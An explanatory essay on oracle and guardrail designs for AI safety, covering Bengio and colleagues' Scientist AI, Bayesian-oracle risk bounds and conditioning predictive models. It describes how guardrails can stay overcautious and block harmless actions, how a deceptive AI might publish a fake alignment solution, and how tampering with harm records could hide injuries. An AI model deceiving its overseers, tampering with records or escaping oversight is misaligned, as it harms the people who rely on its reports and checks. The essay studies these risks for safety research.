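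People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. If an oracle predicts that a flood will kill hundreds, its readers can build a barrier and make the prediction false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that this kind of prediction is useful for assessing risk, and describes a variant in which predictions are hidden only inside the model the system plans with. No real answers are withheld from people, but the model is then no longer checked against real cases in which the answer was hidden.

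Hiding an answer also doesn't make anyone try an action they would otherwise avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. And they can't ask a second oracle the same question on those occasions, because the first oracle's best answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, and a forecast would again influence the outcome.

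Their other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of safe ones. To score a recommendation about which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the recommended project and another chosen at random, then comparing the two. Funding the second project provides evidence about an option that would otherwise have gone untried.

### The parts of the Scientist AI

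*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and allows no training on scores from a predictor's own use. It sets out requirements for a system called Scientist AI but doesn't report building one. The system's core is a Predictor, which gives the probability that a statement is true.

The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset that separates facts from reported claims. Direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements count as facts. The dataset records almost everything else as a claim someone made, with the source and date. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the earth is accelerating upwards.

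During training, the Predictor must also estimate the probability that each reported claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation for why someone made it. If a thousand independent sources report the same thing, its truth may explain all the reports. The claim that the Earth is flat fits badly with the other evidence, so it should get a tiny probability. Users can then ask the Predictor whether something is true. A program trained only to continue human text might treat that as a question about what people would say.

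The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, and its training error is zero only if it does so on every question it can receive. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor *honest*, meaning that its answers don't serve any goal, although they may be mistaken.

Ordinary program code around the Predictor, called the *scaffold*, decides what to release. It includes a *guardrail*, which queries the Predictor for two probabilities of a specified harm, one if the system releases an answer and one if it releases nothing. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. An increase from 1 to 2 per cent raises the log-odds by about 0.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. The same kind of check could vet actions proposed by a separate, untrusted AI agent.

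### Consequence-invariant training

Under the central rule, *consequence-invariance*, developers may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its answers. If they later observe those effects, they may add them as ordinary records to a larger dataset, but only to train a later Predictor.

The Predictor can still calculate the effects of publishing a forecast by treating publication as an intervention, as Ortega and colleagues recommend for a model's own actions. In the bank example, this calculation would show that forecasts of 10 and 99 per cent are both self-consistent. The scaffold then chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. Training has not rewarded the Predictor for favouring 99 per cent.

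The rule excludes some normal business practices, such as running several versions for a year and keeping the one with the best forecasting record. That would favour a version whose forecasts caused the bank runs they predicted, so Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing versions by their accuracy after release.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If a way of swapping future outcomes leaves the past and the prior unchanged, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent for a move to the right is self-fulfilling. A Predictor that treats left and right as mirror images can't steer the marker to +5 from both −3 and +3, because it would have to favour a move to the right at both points, and the symmetry requires opposite leanings there. But it could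 still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse.

### What the safety theorem covers

Without a reward for steering, training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, assuming C is finite. It is harder to show that R and C are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute them directly in practice.

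They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a mental-health chatbot could cause serious harm only if its guardrail underestimated the risk 100 times for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only an illustration. A single misunderstanding of mental illness could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share might then be much closer to 1 per cent. They accept that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, but argue that it would be rare and that training would not favour it.

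The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by what is true. Suppose the dataset gives a 0.1 per cent chance that a new compound is a deadly gas, and it is one. An honest Predictor reports 0.1 per cent, so the guardrail may release the recipe, which could kill people. The theorem doesn't count this Predictor as dangerous, because the posterior gave the deaths a low probability. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also assume that nobody has rigged the prior or the dataset, but hypotheses that make deliberately false predictions might have too much weight even in an unrigged prior.

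They have to assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe throughout its use. Fifty answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 would all pass a threshold of 0.5, but if their effects added up, together they would multiply the odds of harm by almost 150.

### Which of the guardrail's predictions are ever checked

If a guardrail blocks an action because it predicts harm, nobody sees what the action would have done. Bengio and colleagues do not spell out this difficulty, but it follows from how a guardrail works.

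| | The action would cause harm | The action would be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail blocks it | Nobody sees that the warning was right | Nobody sees that the warning was wrong |
| Guardrail allows it | People discover the error by suffering the harm | The lack of harm supports the prediction |

Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions and the guardrail blocks 100 of them. The records will contain outcomes for only the other 900, so they will look the same whether all of the blocked actions would have caused harm or none would have. Bail records have the same gap, because they don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. A later Predictor trained on the agent's records will get no direct evidence about what the 100 blocked actions would have caused.

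Any guardrail that always acts on its own warnings has this gap, so consequence-invariance doesn't create it. Including deployment results in a later dataset doesn't close it. The result is a version of the hot stove effect in which only the harm that the guardrail was supposed to prevent can correct overconfidence. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that include an AI system escaping human oversight, after which there might be no chance to train a better Predictor.

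General laws can partly make up for the missing evidence, as they do for the hand in the fire. The design requires every future event to work by the same causal mechanism as some past event, so evidence about known poisons bears on a new one. When even the worst predicted outcome is minor, the scaffold could also allow a few blocked actions at random, much as a court could release a few defendants at random. But nobody should test the most serious warnings this way.

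### Risk bounds that assume the truth is on the list

An earlier proposal limits how far a guardrail can underestimate harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory of the world. The average of the members' estimates of harm could be far below the correct estimate, but the highest can't be below it.

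Their guardrail applies this idea to the leading hypotheses, using the same ranking rule as Cohen and Hutter's cautious imitator. Suppose a hypothesis with 5 per cent of the weight gives an action an 80 per cent chance of causing harm, and all the others give it 0.1 per cent. The weighted average is about 4 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average and tolerated a 5 per cent chance of harm would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses the 80 per cent figure and blocks it.

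The guarantee holds only if the guardrail's set of hypotheses includes the true one, with a prior weight above zero. As with the cautious imitator, the designers also need some idea of that weight to decide which hypotheses count as leading.

A tighter bound applies after enough data, and the true hypothesis ends up with nearly all the weight, if each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution and no two hypotheses predict the same distribution of observations. Without these conditions, the true hypothesis can remain behind a false one. In an example from the same paper, the true hypothesis gives the first observation a 10 per cent chance and its rival gives it 100 per cent. If the two start out equally likely, the odds on the true hypothesis fall to 1 to 10 and stay there, because the two agree about everything afterwards.

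The cautious guardrail requires only that the true hypothesis remain among the leading ones, not that it rank first. This makes it well suited to actions that nobody has tried, because a correct warning about such an action loses no weight while it is untested. A false warning also keeps its weight, so the guardrail may block a harmless action forever. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

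One experiment tested guardrails on a ten-armed bandit that explodes when a reward is too high. The most rewarding arm exploded on half of its pulls. When the guardrail considered very few hypotheses, the agent often died early. When it considered many, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a number in between, the agent did about as well as it did with a guardrail that used the average. The test was favourable because the true hypothesis was always on the list and each arm's rewards gave evidence about the others.

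The records of harm used as evidence must also be accurate. One hypothesis might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone *records* it. Their predictions match while the records are accurate. If the records ever fail, the data will favour the second hypothesis, under which hiding an injury counts the same as preventing it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest defining tampering with the records as a harm in itself, so that a guardrail could try to prevent the first instance of tampering.

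### Asking language models about worlds that will never exist

Most current language models are first trained to predict text, and people can ask them about any situation they can describe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposed using this ability to get useful work from powerful models. The prompt acts as an observation, and the model predicts what would come next in a world containing that text. For example, it might predict what safety researchers would write if they had many more years to work.

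A prompt specifies only what someone would observe, not what is true. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title of a paper presenting a full solution to AI alignment, it wrote that no single solution existed. When they labelled the paper as a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. The label made such a claim more likely, but this doesn't show that the model had a solution.

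Unlikely prompts can also have unwelcome explanations. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that people will publish what looks like a full solution next year, and a one in 1,000 chance that a deceptive AI system will publish a convincing fake. If the prompt implies that such a paper exists, a perfectly accurate model should give the fake a probability of about 91 per cent, and so might write it. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a major danger of asking for work far beyond what people normally produce.

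They also doubted that the models of the time were really predicting the future. One version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Yet it sometimes accepted an article dated 2100 after rejecting it with a 2050 date, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. These informal trials used models that are now several generations old, and they didn't measure how accurate the models' predictions were.

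Mixtral's long silences in the later experiment suggest that a model can predict ordinary text well and still be wrong about what people would do in a strange situation. But one kind of conversation is little evidence of how common such errors are.

Nobody can directly test an answer about a situation that never arises, but researchers can test a model on events after its training data end, or in a simulated world where they can run both alternatives. Good results would be evidence of general skill, but extending them to the untested situation requires assuming that it works like the tested ones. The Scientist AI's separation of facts from claims would help users ask what would be *true* in that situation instead of what someone would write about it, but they still couldn't observe the outcome to check the answer.
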